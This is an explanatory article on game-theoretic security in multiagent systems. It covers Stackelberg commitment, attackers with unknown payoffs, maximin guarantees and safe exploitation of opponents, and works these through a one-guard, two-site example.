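# Security in multiagent systems against adversaries whose actions or payoffs are unknown

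## Attackers, defenders and payoffs: the basic concepts

In a multiagent system, several agents share one environment and each chooses its own actions. The agents may be robots, programs, people or whole organisations. Security, in this literature, is the system's ability to deal with threats that other agents cause on purpose. This is much harder when the defenders do not know what their attackers can do or what they want. *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a team of drones watching over a region in a humanitarian crisis. Hostile people there may disrupt food convoys, harm refugees or shoot at the drones, and the defenders cannot know in advance what these people will try or how much each result is worth to them.

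Most work on the problem uses game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Some methods aim for guarantees that hold whatever the attacker wants. Others make the defender hard to predict, assign probabilities to several possible attackers, assume rough limits on the attacker's preferences, or estimate those preferences from past attacks. Each relaxes a simpler model in which the defender knows exactly what the attacker can do and how much the attacker values every outcome.

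### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A security game has a defender, which protects something, and an attacker, which threatens it. Either can be a group that acts as one, such as a police force or a terrorist organisation (An and Tambe, *Game Theory for Security*). An action is something an agent can do. For example, a museum guard can stand at the north door or the south door. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent. If a thief takes a famous painting, the museum's payoff might be −10 and the thief's only 3, because famous paintings are hard to sell. The two payoffs need not be equal and opposite, and in security they usually aren't. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) notes that an attacker may care about the cost of mounting the attack or the propaganda value of a target, which may hardly matter to the defender.

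When outcomes depend on chance, agents compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by probability. *MLN-EIGS* (2026) models patrols trying to stop an attacker from escaping through a road network. The defender receives 1 if a patrol intercepts the attacker and 0 if not, so its expected payoff is the probability of interception.

A pure strategy is a single action or, in longer games, one complete plan. A mixed strategy chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. For example, a guard might watch the north door with probability 2/3 and the south door with probability 1/3. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against what the other agents do. If both doors lead to the same painting, a thief's best response to this guard is to use the south door. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of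 its pure strategies, so it can't exceed the highest of them, and at least one best response is always a pure strategy. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) uses this fact to treat the attacker's response as a single plan, as does most of the field.

In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no agent can gain by changing strategy alone. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping right is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping left. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) proved that every game with finitely many agents and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if agents may choose randomly among their pure strategies. The proof maps each combination of strategies to the combinations that are best responses to it. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some combination is a best response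 to itself.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one agent gains the other loses, as in a bet between two people. Nash observed that in a two-person zero-sum game, each agent's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. That payoff is also the most the agent can guarantee itself (its maximin value). Neither property holds for games in general, and Korzhyk and colleagues report that the security games behind deployed systems were not zero-sum.

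### Committing first

Nash equilibrium suits agents that act without seeing one another's choices. In security, the attacker can often observe the defender before acting. Police patrol the same streets for months, and a burglar can watch them before picking a house. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm sets its output first and its rivals respond. One agent, the leader (in security, the defender), commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and then acts.

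The leader often comes out ahead, even though only the follower sees the other's strategy before choosing. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) uses a small payoff table to show why. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| **First row** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Second row** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

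If both players choose at the same time, a sensible leader plays the first row, because it gives the leader more than the second whichever column the follower picks (2 rather than 1 in the left column, 4 rather than 3 in the right). The follower can work this out, so it picks the left column, which gives it 1 rather than 0. These choices form the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 2.

If the leader openly commits to the second row before the follower chooses, the follower goes right, because it prefers 2 to 0, and the leader gets 3. The second row is worse for the leader in every column, but committing to it helps because it changes the follower's choice. Committing to an even mix of the rows is better still. The follower then averages 0.5 from the left column and 1 from the right, so it still goes right, and the leader gets the average of 4 and 3, which is 3.5.

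The leader can increase its expected payoff further. Let p be the probability that it plays the first row. The follower expects p from the left column and 2(1 − p) from the right, so it chooses the right column as long as p is at most 2/3. The leader then expects 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which grows with p. Its best mix is therefore two thirds on the first row and one third on the second, which gives it 11/3, or about 3.67. At this point the follower is indifferent between the columns, and the calculation assumes that it chooses the right column, which the leader prefers. If p is above 2/3, the follower switches to the left column and the leader's expected payoff falls to at most 2.

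This depends on the commitment being real. Once the follower has chosen right, the leader would prefer to play the first row for certain and get 4. If the follower suspects this, it will choose left, and the leader will get only 2 again. A patrol force can make its commitment believable by following its published or observable probabilities day after day.

The advantage is general. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proved that a leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its Nash payoffs in the same game. This is mainly because a leader could always commit to its Nash strategy, so being able to commit to something else can only help. An and Tambe describe the Stackelberg solution as a refinement of Nash equilibrium, but this is too loose, because the best commitment in the table above plays the second row a third of the time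 and no Nash equilibrium uses that row.

### One guard and two sites

A smaller problem, closer to security, is enough to show what each kind of knowledge about an attacker is worth. One guard protects two sites and can be at only one of them. The attacker strikes one site. If the guard is there, nothing happens and both sides get 0. An unguarded site 1 is worth 4 to the attacker and costs the defender 1. An unguarded site 2 is worth 2 to the attacker and costs the defender 5. One might imagine a shop full of cash beside a records office: thieves want the cash, but the owner could replace it and could not replace the records. With the defender's payoff first:

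| | Attack on site 1 | Attack on site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard at site 1** | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| **Guard at site 2** | −1, 4 | 0, 0 |

Let c be the coverage of site 1, meaning the probability that the guard is there. The coverage of site 2 is then 1 − c. The attacker has watched long enough to know c, but does not know where the guard is today. It expects 4(1 − c) from attacking site 1 and 2c from attacking site 2, which are equal when c = 2/3. If c is below 2/3, the attacker prefers site 1 and the defender's expected loss is 1 − c. If c is above 2/3, the attacker prefers site 2 and the defender's expected loss is 5c.

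| c | Attacker expects at site 1 | Attacker expects at site 2 | Attacker's choice | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | site 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | site 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.66 | 1.36 | 1.32 | site 1 | 0.34 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | indifferent | 0.33 or 3.33 |
| 0.67 | 1.32 | 1.34 | site 2 | 3.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | site 2 | 5 |

The best commitment is c = 2/3, with the attacker going to site 1 and an expected loss of 1/3. The guard spends most of the time at site 1, even though the defender cares more about the records office. This protects site 1 as much as possible while the attacker still prefers it to the records office.

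This solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender chooses the best commitment given how the attacker will respond, and the attacker responds optimally to any commitment, breaking ties in the defender's favor. *MLN-EIGS* still describes this equilibrium as the standard solution concept for Stackelberg security games.

The third condition has the attacker break ties in the defender's favour, which an attacker has no obvious reason to do. At c = 2/3 the attacker expects 4/3 at either site, but the defender would lose 10/3 if the attacker picked site 2, ten times the loss at site 1. The usual justification is that the defender can remove the tie with a small change in c. At c = 0.66 the attacker strictly prefers site 1, and the defender's loss rises only from 0.333 to 0.34. According to Korzhyk and colleagues, the tie-breaking rule serves only to make the optimum well defined.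 Without it, the defender could keep improving by moving c closer to 2/3 but would never reach a best value.

That defence is sound if the defender knows the attacker's payoffs exactly. Suppose that site 2 is really worth 2.1 to the attacker rather than 2. At c = 2/3, the attacker expects 1.4 from site 2 and 1.33 from site 1, so it attacks site 2. Even c = 0.66 is no longer safe. A five per cent error in one payoff has multiplied the defender's loss by ten. By construction, the optimal commitment lies at the point where the attacker is indifferent between the two sites, so a small error can change which site it attacks. The attacker's payoffs determine where that point is, while the defender's costs, 1 and 5, determine only which side of it the defender prefers.

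Randomizing helps only when the attacker responds to the probabilities and not to the day's draw, so the draw must also stay secret. If the attacker could see where the guard stood before choosing, it would always attack the other site. A guard following c = 2/3 would then lose 5 two thirds of the time and 1 otherwise, about 3.67 on average, while a guard who always stayed at site 2 would lose only 1. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) states the general rule for monitoring a network, which is that a mix can do no better than the best single configuration if the attacker learns the actual configuration first.

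The attacker may also be unable to watch the defender, in which case the two sides in effect move simultaneously and Nash equilibrium applies. In the two-site game the guard's probability stays at 2/3, since at any other value the attacker would prefer one site and the guard would then want to cover it. The attacker now has to mix too, going to site 1 with probability 5/6 so that the defender has the same expected loss wherever the guard is placed. That loss is 5/6, compared with 1/3 under commitment. It is higher even though the defender's strategy is the same, because the attacker now sometimes goes to site 2.

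Korzhyk and colleagues proved that this agreement in coverage holds in a broad class of security games. If a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, and the attacker can attack only one target, then the defender's strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy. A defender in such a game who is unsure whether the attacker is watching can therefore play the Stackelberg strategy.

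The two models require the attacker to know quite different things. An attacker that moves second needs to know only the coverage, not the defender's payoffs. An attacker that cannot observe the coverage must reason about the defender's payoffs to predict it, which Korzhyk and colleagues consider much harder to justify in practice. The defender, however, needs the attacker's payoffs (4 and 2 in the example) to compute its best commitment, and these are the information it is least likely to have.

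### Decisions over time

The guard in the example makes one choice a day, and today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's. For an agent whose actions have lasting effects, the standard model is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward for each step and a discount factor. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action, and the discount factor sets how much later rewards count. For a patrol drone, the state might be its position, the actions the directions it can fly, the transitions the effect of wind on where it ends up, and the reward the value of the ground it surveys. A policy gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. In the planning problem of Paruchuri and colleagues, a linear program finds the policy with the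 highest expected reward, and that policy is deterministic, meaning that in every state one action has probability 1. An attacker who has learned such a policy and can tell what state the drone is in knows its next action with certainty.

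## What security means and what may be unknown about an attacker

The definition of security in this literature comes from a series of workshops held from 2004 to 2006. *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* (Barley, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2009), which collects the workshop papers, defines security as concerning threats that other agents cause intentionally, and safety as concerning all other threats to the system's goals. For example, it is a security failure if someone shoots down a drone, but a safety failure if the drone's battery dies in the cold.

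In 2006, Paruchuri and colleagues called this the common definition of security, but they cited no source for it, so it is hard to tell how common it was. *Coordinating Randomized Policies for Increasing Security of Agent Systems*, a later paper by Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, repeated the definition and cited only the 2006 paper for it.

The definition of security does not depend on what the defender knows. Stopping a burglar is a security problem even if the police fully know the burglar's habits. The 2006 paper studies one case, that of unseen adversaries whose actions or payoffs are unknown.

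### Security and safety

In *What Is Security Engineering?*, Anderson (2020) defines the field more broadly than the workshops do, as building systems that stay dependable in the face of "malice, error, or mischance". The workshops would class error and mischance as safety. Anderson still treats malice as a separate problem, because ordinary engineering skills deal only with error and mischance, and a security engineer also has to study past attacks, much as a chess player studies old games.

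The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) limits security to intentional acts in its 2022 glossary, as the workshops did. But it defines safety as protection from harmful radiation whatever the cause, so sabotage of a reactor involves both safety and security. The agency concedes that there is no exact distinction between the two.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) drops the requirement that threats be intentional. Its definition of multi-agent security covers threats that emerge or grow through the interactions of AI agents, and its list of possible attackers includes agents that misbehave unintentionally. Private data that leaks as agents pass it along would count, even if nobody wanted it to leak. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) still uses the older split between unintentional and intentional harm, much as the workshops do.

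The split has practical consequences. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) argues that measures that reduce accidental harm from AI systems are not robust enough against adversaries. The guard with two sites shows one reason. Suppose the danger is fire, and one fire breaks out each day, equally likely at either site. A guard who is there puts it out. If the guard is at site 1 with probability c, the expected loss is half of 1 − c plus half of 5c, or 0.5 + 2c. The best plan is therefore c = 0, where the guard never leaves site 2 and the defender loses 0.5 on average.

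The defender has no reason to randomize here, because a fire doesn't look for the unguarded site. An attacker facing c = 0 would strike site 1 every time, and the defender would lose 1, three times the 1/3 it would lose at c = 2/3. The plan made for the attacker also does poorly against fires, since at c = 2/3 the defender would lose 1.83 to them on average.

### What the defender may not know

"Unknown attacker" can mean several things, and they affect the guard's plan in different ways.

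The defender may not know whether there is an attacker. In the two-site game, this uncertainty doesn't change the best plan, because the guard has nothing else to do. It does change the expected loss, which at c = 2/3 falls from 1/3 to 1/30 if an attacker turns up on one day in ten. The probability of an attack affects the plan only when the guard's time has some other use, such as fighting fires.

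The attacker's abilities matter much more. Suppose it can strike both sites on the same day. It will always do so, and the defender will lose whichever site is unguarded. That loss is 5 with probability c and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4c on average. The best plan is now c = 0, with a loss of 1, while c = 2/3 gives an average loss of 3.67. An attacker facing the drones in the 2006 paper has many more possible actions, including jamming their sensors.

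The defender may also be wrong about how well the attacker reasons. At c = 0.66, the attacker expects only 0.04 more from site 1 than from site 2. A perfect reasoner picks site 1, but an attacker could easily miss so small a difference and pick site 2, in which case the defender loses 3.3 instead of 0.34. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) lists several reasons why a follower may not respond as the leader expects: the follower may fail to find its best response, it may not see the leader's strategy exactly, or the leader may have misjudged the follower's payoffs. It is hard to tell from outside which of these has happened.

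Paruchuri and colleagues assume the worst case about what the attacker observes. Their attacker knows the agents' policy, from long observation or espionage, and can also estimate what the agents currently believe about the world, perhaps by eavesdropping on their sensors or carrying similar ones nearby. They add that a weaker attacker will in general only make the agents more secure. This makes sense because they measure security by the number of yes-or-no questions the attacker needs to find out an agent's next action, and an attacker with an inaccurate copy of the policy never needs fewer questions.

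A less-informed attacker can cause a larger expected loss. Suppose an attacker watches the guard for only four days and treats the share of days spent at site 1 as the real coverage. At c = 2/3, the guard will be at site 1 on three or four of those days with probability 48/81, or about 59%. The attacker then overestimates c and strikes site 2. The defender's expected loss is 2.11, more than six times what it would lose to an attacker who knew c exactly, because the defender's plan relies on the attacker seeing that site 1 is slightly more attractive. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) found that Stackelberg commitments are usually not robust when the follower is even slightly uncertain about them, although they are robust in zero-sum games.

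### The cost of a wrong payoff

Finally, the defender may not know what the attacker wants. If site 2 is worth 3 to the attacker instead of 2, perhaps because someone has offered to buy the records, the attacker will choose site 2 under the plan c = 2/3, and the defender's expected loss will rise from 1/3 to 10/3, as it did at 2.1.

A defender who knew the true value would choose c = 4/7. The attacker is then again indifferent between the sites, and the loss is 3/7 if it goes to site 1. More generally, if site 2 is worth v to the attacker, the best coverage of site 1 is 4/(4 + v), and the loss is v/(4 + v).

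| True value of site 2 to the attacker | Attack at c = 2/3 | Loss at c = 2/3 | Best c | Loss at best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | site 1 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | site 1, by the tie-breaking rule | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | site 2 | 3.33 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 4 | site 2 | 3.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the defender knows the true value of v, a greedier attacker increases the loss only slightly, and the loss never reaches 1 however large v becomes. Almost all of the loss in the third and fourth rows therefore comes from the defender's wrong estimate. Overestimating v adds little to the loss; a defender who thinks v is 2 when it is really 1 loses 0.33 instead of 0.20. A defender with no estimate who just left the guard at site 2 would lose at most 1, so in this game acting on a wrong estimate can be much worse than having none.

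Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that jumps like the one in this example are typical. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single optimal commitment, and that commitment is unstable if it mixes actions.

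The harm is usually not trivial either. If the leader's payoffs are uniform between −W and W, the probability that the optimum is mixed and its worst tie lowers the leader's payoff by at most Δ is of the order of Δ/W, which is small when W is large. Zero-sum games are an exception, because whenever the follower is indifferent between two responses, the leader is too. The payoffs in security games are not random, and the theorem ignores their structure, but ties like the one in the two-site game are evidently to be expected whenever the best plan is mixed.

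### Known odds, unknown odds and surprises

A defender can be unsure which attacker it faces and still have a fairly good model. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues distinguish having no model of the adversary from having a partial one. In their partial model, the defender knows the actions and payoffs of every possible adversary and how likely each adversary is, but not which one is active.

Suppose that site 2 is worth 3 to some attackers and 2 to the rest. If the defender knows that one attacker in a hundred is of the first type, it should keep c = 2/3, because its expected loss is 0.36, compared with 0.43 at c = 4/7. If the share is one in ten, the expected loss at c = 2/3 rises to 0.63, and the defender should move to c = 4/7. In both cases the defender can choose c without knowing which type it faces, because it knows how common each type is.

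Often nobody knows the share. According to the IAEA, safety analysts can often calculate risks from the frequencies of random events, but likelihoods in security usually depend on human decisions and so are very unlikely to be quantifiable. Anderson reports that safety engineers use the word "uncertainty" only for risks that cannot be quantified. The owner of the two sites may know only that the value is either 2 or 3, and then needs a way to choose between 2/3 and 4/7 without using an average.

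The defender may also have overlooked a possibility entirely. If a tunnel lets the attacker reach both sites unseen and the defender hasn't thought of it, the payoff table has no column for it. The defender then can't assign the tunnel a probability or include it in a worst case. Anderson, following the security writer Bruce Schneier, defines a hack as something that a system's rules permit but its designers neither anticipated nor wanted, and gives tax loopholes as an example. Game theorists study such gaps using models of unawareness.

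### Hard cases

Suppose a delivery robot parks in a corridor to save itself a few seconds, and ten other robots have to wait. The robot meant to park, but it wasn't trying to delay anyone. This is a security problem if "cause intentionally" only requires intending the act. The more natural reading requires intending the harm, which makes this a safety problem instead.

In *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička tried to settle such cases with a formula based on the sum of all agents' payoffs. An action is adversarial if the agent could have made that sum much higher while giving up little or none of its own payoff, and intentionally adversarial if the agent knew this. By this definition, the robot becomes an intentional adversary once it knows about the queue behind it.

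The definitions of Rehák and colleagues describe bad neighbours reasonably well, but they don't work for burglars. If an attacker steals from site 1 when it is unguarded, the attacker gains 4 and the defender loses 1, so the total rises by 3. No other choice open to the attacker does better, so the theft counts as a cooperative action. Security concerns the harm to a particular defender, which the attacker's gain can outweigh in a sum over everybody.

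Faulty agents are easier to classify, at least in principle. A drone whose broken sensor reports a clear road where there is a landmine has no intentions, so this is a matter of safety. But its teammates receive the same message that a saboteur would have sent. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) treats faulty and adversarial agents together, noting that one of either kind can set off failures throughout a multi-agent system, and that letting other agents review or challenge its output can considerably improve recovery. A second drone that checks the road will catch the false report whatever its cause, but a saboteur who knows about the second drone can wait until it is elsewhere.

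If someone steals a drone's control key and flies the drone into the convoy it was escorting, the harmful action comes from a member of the team. This is still a security problem, because the hijacker is another agent who intends the harm. Insider attacks are not unusual. Anderson names a bank's own staff as the main threat to its bookkeeping system, with about one per cent of branch employees losing their jobs each year, mostly for petty dishonesty. Banks typically require two people to authorize a large transfer. Schroeder de Witt notes that when several members of a system may be compromised, security engineers typically assume that a single adversary controls all of them.

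### Whether intention matters when payoffs are unknown

A more general objection to defining security by intention is that knowing a threat is intentional does not help a defender predict it if the defender knows nothing about the attacker's payoffs. Any action is the best choice under some set of payoffs. An attack on site 2 is optimal for anyone who values site 2 highly enough, and flying a drone in circles over an empty field is optimal for an operator whose goal is to do that. Preparing for every possible set of payoffs therefore means preparing for every possible behaviour, including faults. Rehák and colleagues cite a definition from another branch of the field that defines adversaries as agents whose goals no utility function can describe.

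This is right about a single attack, but not about a series of attacks by an attacker who sees the coverage, responds optimally and keeps the same payoffs. If the sites are worth v₁ and v₂ to the attacker, both positive, it compares v₁(1 − c) with v₂c. As c rises, the first amount shrinks and the second grows, so an attacker who prefers site 2 at c = 0.5 must also prefer it at every higher c. No fixed values can therefore explain an attack on site 2 at c = 0.5 and another on site 1 at c = 0.7, though fires could easily produce that pattern.

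An intentional attacker also responds to the defence, and can do so in ways the defender did not plan for. A faulty cash machine may lose just as much money, but the fault does not adapt to the repair. Anderson describes how criminals adapted to the defences in online banking. The security mechanisms of the 1990s protected the bank, so criminals began to attack its customers, using bogus websites to collect their passwords. Many banks responded by texting customers a code for each login or payment. Criminals then went to phone shops, posed as the customers and took over their phone numbers.

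The remedy also depends on the source of the harm. Schroeder de Witt points out that the damage may look the same whether a human ordered it or an agent's training produced it, but tighter access controls help against a malicious user, while a badly trained agent may need a different reward.

But the reply depends on the other things the defender doesn't know. An attacker whose aims change from month to month, or who never learns the coverage, can strike the two sites in any order. Against that attacker, the defender can count only on what its plan achieves under every possible attack.

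## Guarantees that do not depend on the attacker's payoffs

A defender can calculate its expected payoff from a plan under every possible attack without knowing the attacker's payoffs. The maximin strategy is the plan with the highest minimum expected payoff across those attacks, and that minimum is called the guaranteed value.

In the two-site game, the defender loses 1 − c on average from an attack on site 1 and 5c from an attack on site 2. The first loss falls as c rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at c = 1/6. The guard then spends five days out of six at the records office, and the expected loss is 5/6 whichever site the attacker chooses. Always guarding the records office would guarantee only that the loss is at most 1, so randomizing helps here too.

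The calculation does not use the attacker's payoffs of 4 and 2. The defender needs only its own losses and a complete list of the possible attacks. It does not need to know how well the attacker reasons or what the attacker has seen. At c = 2/3, the defender lost 2.11 on average to the attacker who watched for only four days and misjudged the coverage. At c = 1/6, the defender loses 5/6 to the same attacker, because the attacker's mistake no longer affects the defender's loss.

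No plan can guarantee a smaller loss, because an attacker whose only aim is to hurt the defender can strike site 1 with probability 5/6, which costs the defender 5/6 on average wherever the guard stands. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides' best guarantees meet in this way in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, write his minimax theorem as

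max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y),

where x and y are the two players' mixed strategies and u is the first player's expected payoff. On the left the first player commits and the second replies, and on the right the second player commits first. The number on both sides is the value of the game. The real game need not be zero-sum, but the guarantee holds anyway, since an attacker bent purely on harm is the worst one the defender could face.

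The guarantee covers only the average loss, and only for attacks on the list. The guard is at site 1 on one day in six, and an attack on the records that day still causes a loss of 5. At c = 1/6, an attacker who can strike both sites at once, or who can see where the guard is, causes an average loss of 1.67, twice the guaranteed maximum.

### What the guarantee costs

A defender who knew that the attacker valued the sites at 4 and 2 would lose only 1/3, so the maximin plan costs an extra 1/2 per attack. The difference depends on the attacker. If the records were almost worthless to everyone else, an informed defender could keep the guard at site 1 nearly all the time and lose almost nothing, while the maximin plan would still lose 5/6. The difference vanishes if site 2 is worth 20 to the attacker. That is five times the value of site 1, the same ratio as between the defender's own losses.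 (The formula v/(4 + v) for the informed defender's loss holds only up to that point. Beyond it, the defender does better to let the attack fall on site 2, and the loss is 20/(4 + v), which shrinks as v grows.)

In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) consider the main weakness of maximin play to be that it assumes an optimal opponent with goals opposite to one's own, and so yields too little against other opponents.

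Often the defender has an estimate of the attacker's payoffs and trusts it only partly. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) models such cases by assuming that each opponent does whatever is worst for the defender with some probability ε, and otherwise plays a best response. The same assumption can be applied to a guard who commits in advance. For c between 1/6 and 2/3, an attacker with the estimated payoffs goes to site 1 and a worst-case attacker goes to site 2, so the expected loss is

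(1 − ε)(1 − c) + 5εc.

This falls as c increases if ε is below 1/6, and rises if ε is above 1/6. A defender who is more than five-sixths sure of its estimate should therefore choose c = 2/3, and a less confident one should choose c = 1/6.

### Comparing the guarantee with equilibrium

The defender also loses 5/6 in the Nash equilibrium of the two-site game, when the attacker cannot watch the guard. Tennenholtz (2011), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, proved that this equality holds for a class of games with two players and two actions each. In these games, no action dominates another, and no player is indifferent between its actions once the other player's action is fixed. If a player's maximin strategy is mixed, the value it guarantees equals the player's expected payoff in a Nash equilibrium.

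In equilibrium, the attacker's mix must leave the guard indifferent between the sites, so the guard's expected loss depends only on the guard's own payoffs. The maximin strategy uses the same four payoffs to make the expected loss equal across attacks, and the algebra gives the same value, 5/6. But the equilibrium strategy, which puts the guard at site 1 with probability 2/3, gives this loss only if the attacker mixes as predicted. If the attacker always goes for the records, the expected loss is 10/3. Under the maximin strategy, it is 5/6 whichever site is attacked.

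When the maximin strategy is a single action, the result can fail. In Tennenholtz's counterexample, a player's first action yields 100 or 40, depending on the opponent's action, and its second yields 60 or 50. The player can guarantee 50 by always taking the second action, but its expected payoff in the only equilibrium is 52.

For larger games, Tennenholtz asked how large the ratio of the equilibrium payoff to the guaranteed payoff can be. In one case, many senders in a network each choose between a fast line and a slow one, and those on the same line share its value. If the slow line is worth half as much as the fast one, the safe strategy uses the slow line with probability 2/3, so that other senders do equal damage by crowding either line. With many senders and a slow line worth at least half as much as the fast one, the ratio is at most 9/8. For any two speeds, it is at most 4/3, because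 a sender can always take the fast line when the other is very slow.

In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid, the ratio approaches e, about 2.72, as the number of bidders grows. This guarantee still requires that the distribution of the item's value to the other bidders be known, and that nobody bid more than the item is worth to them.

A defender whom the attacker can watch can also do better than equilibrium. In the two-site game, if the attacker cannot see the coverage and plays its equilibrium strategy, knowing the attacker's payoffs does not reduce the defender's loss below the guaranteed 5/6. That knowledge reduces the loss to 1/3 when the attacker can see the coverage, because the defender can then use the coverage to steer the attack.

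### Taking advantage of mistakes without risking the guarantee

A defender that repeatedly meets the same attacker may notice that the attacker nearly always goes to site 1. Moving the guard there would reduce the loss but expose the records if the pattern changed. Research on safe exploitation, mostly in poker and other zero-sum games, studies how far a player can exploit such patterns without falling below the guaranteed value. A defender that does not know the attacker's payoffs can use the same methods by treating its own losses as the attacker's gains.

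Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent without risking its own guarantee. As Jeary and Turrini describe the method, the player keeps a running total of "gifts", meaning what the opponent has given away by playing badly. The player may then adopt a riskier strategy as long as its worst-case loss is no more than that total. In one version, the player waits until the total is large enough to cover the risk of a full best response to the opponent's apparent habits. In another, the player risks the current total at each step.

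The two-site game has no gifts so far, because at c = 1/6 both attacks give the defender an expected loss of exactly 5/6, so neither is a mistake. Suppose, though, that the attacker sometimes does not attack. On such a day the defender loses 0 instead of the 5/6 that the guarantee allowed, so it has 5/6 in its account. The next day it can accept a worst-case expected loss of 5/6 + 5/6, which permits c = 1/3. If the attacker then strikes site 1, the expected loss is 2/3 instead of 5/6, and the account grows by the difference. The table shows the results for a defender that always risks its whole account, with one day of no attack and then an attack on site 1 every day.

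| Day | Account at the start | Coverage of site 1 | Expected loss if site 1 is attacked | Expected loss if site 2 is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no attack) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 2.27 |
| 8 | 2.49 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 3.32 |

By day 8 the defender has reached almost the coverage it would have chosen had it known the attacker's payoffs, and its average expected loss can't have exceeded 5/6 a day at any point. It should keep that coverage, because above 2/3 an attacker who values the sites at 4 and 2 would switch to the records, and a single such attack would empty the account. The more patient version would need five quiet days before moving the guard to site 1 permanently.

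McCracken and Bowling had earlier proposed a method that needs no gifts to start. Their player grants itself a small allowance at each step, proportional to 1/t at step t. The total allowance keeps growing, but its average per step goes to zero, so the guarantee holds only in the long run. They added the method to 24 programs from rock-paper-scissors competitions, all of which tried to predict their opponents. Fifteen scored significantly better, and none significantly worse. The gains went mostly to weak programs, which had been losing to opponents they could not predict.

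The method with gifts is "safe" only in the narrow sense that it keeps the promised average loss of 5/6 a day. An attacker who understood the account could repeatedly stay at home one day and strike the records the next. A guard who stuck to c = 1/6 would then lose 5/6 every two days, while one who spent the account would lose 5/3, twice as much.

Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, give a stronger guarantee, relative to what the maximin strategy would have earned against the same moves. Their algorithm starts out playing almost entirely maximin, with a small weight on a learning rule. Whenever past rounds suggest that maximin is doing clearly worse than some alternative, the algorithm doubles that weight and restarts the learning. If costs lie between 0 and 1, its expected total cost exceeds that of the maximin strategy by at most 1, however long the game lasts.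 Scaled to the two-site game, this limit is a total of 5. The algorithm's shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight grows no faster than about the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

The result requires the maximin strategy to use every action with some probability, as it does when c = 1/6. It also compares the defender with the best plan in hindsight, holding the attacker's moves fixed. After a hundred attacks on site 1, that plan is to guard site 1 every time, although an attacker who was watching would have changed its target long before. Doing well by this measure therefore doesn't reduce the defender's loss to the 1/3 it could achieve by influencing the attacker's choice of target.

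More recent methods check each strategy just before using it. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a program that builds a cautious model of its opponent from how often the opponent takes each action, computes a response, and then searches the whole game for the reply that would hurt this response most. If the loss would exceed a fixed budget, the program discards the response. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but cannot push it over the budget. In Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker, the method won 6.2 times as much as a rule that deviated only once it had firm evidence of a profit, and it stayed within budget throughout. Mixing a best response into the safe strategy, using the same evidence, exceeded the budget more than thirteenfold. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies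 the same kind of limit on losses to moves that a player makes only to learn about its opponent.

The search for the worst reply is exact only when the game is small enough to search completely. For games too large to solve, Jeary and Turrini replace the guaranteed value with the worst case of the player's existing approximate strategy. For example, a guard who had roughly estimated c = 0.2 would try to lose no more than 1.

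### Many agents, some with unknown aims

The settings so far have had one defender and one attacker. A team of drones or a network of computers has many defenders, and some may turn out to be attackers. Nash equilibrium offers weak protection here, because two agents might gain by deviating together, and a single agent with unusual aims might hurt all the others.

Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern proposed a pair of stronger requirements in 2006. A joint strategy, which assigns a strategy to every agent, is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k agents can gain by deviating from it. It is t-immune if the agents who follow it are no worse off when up to t others deviate in any way. A joint strategy with both properties is (k,t)-robust, so a Nash equilibrium is a (1,0)-robust joint strategy.

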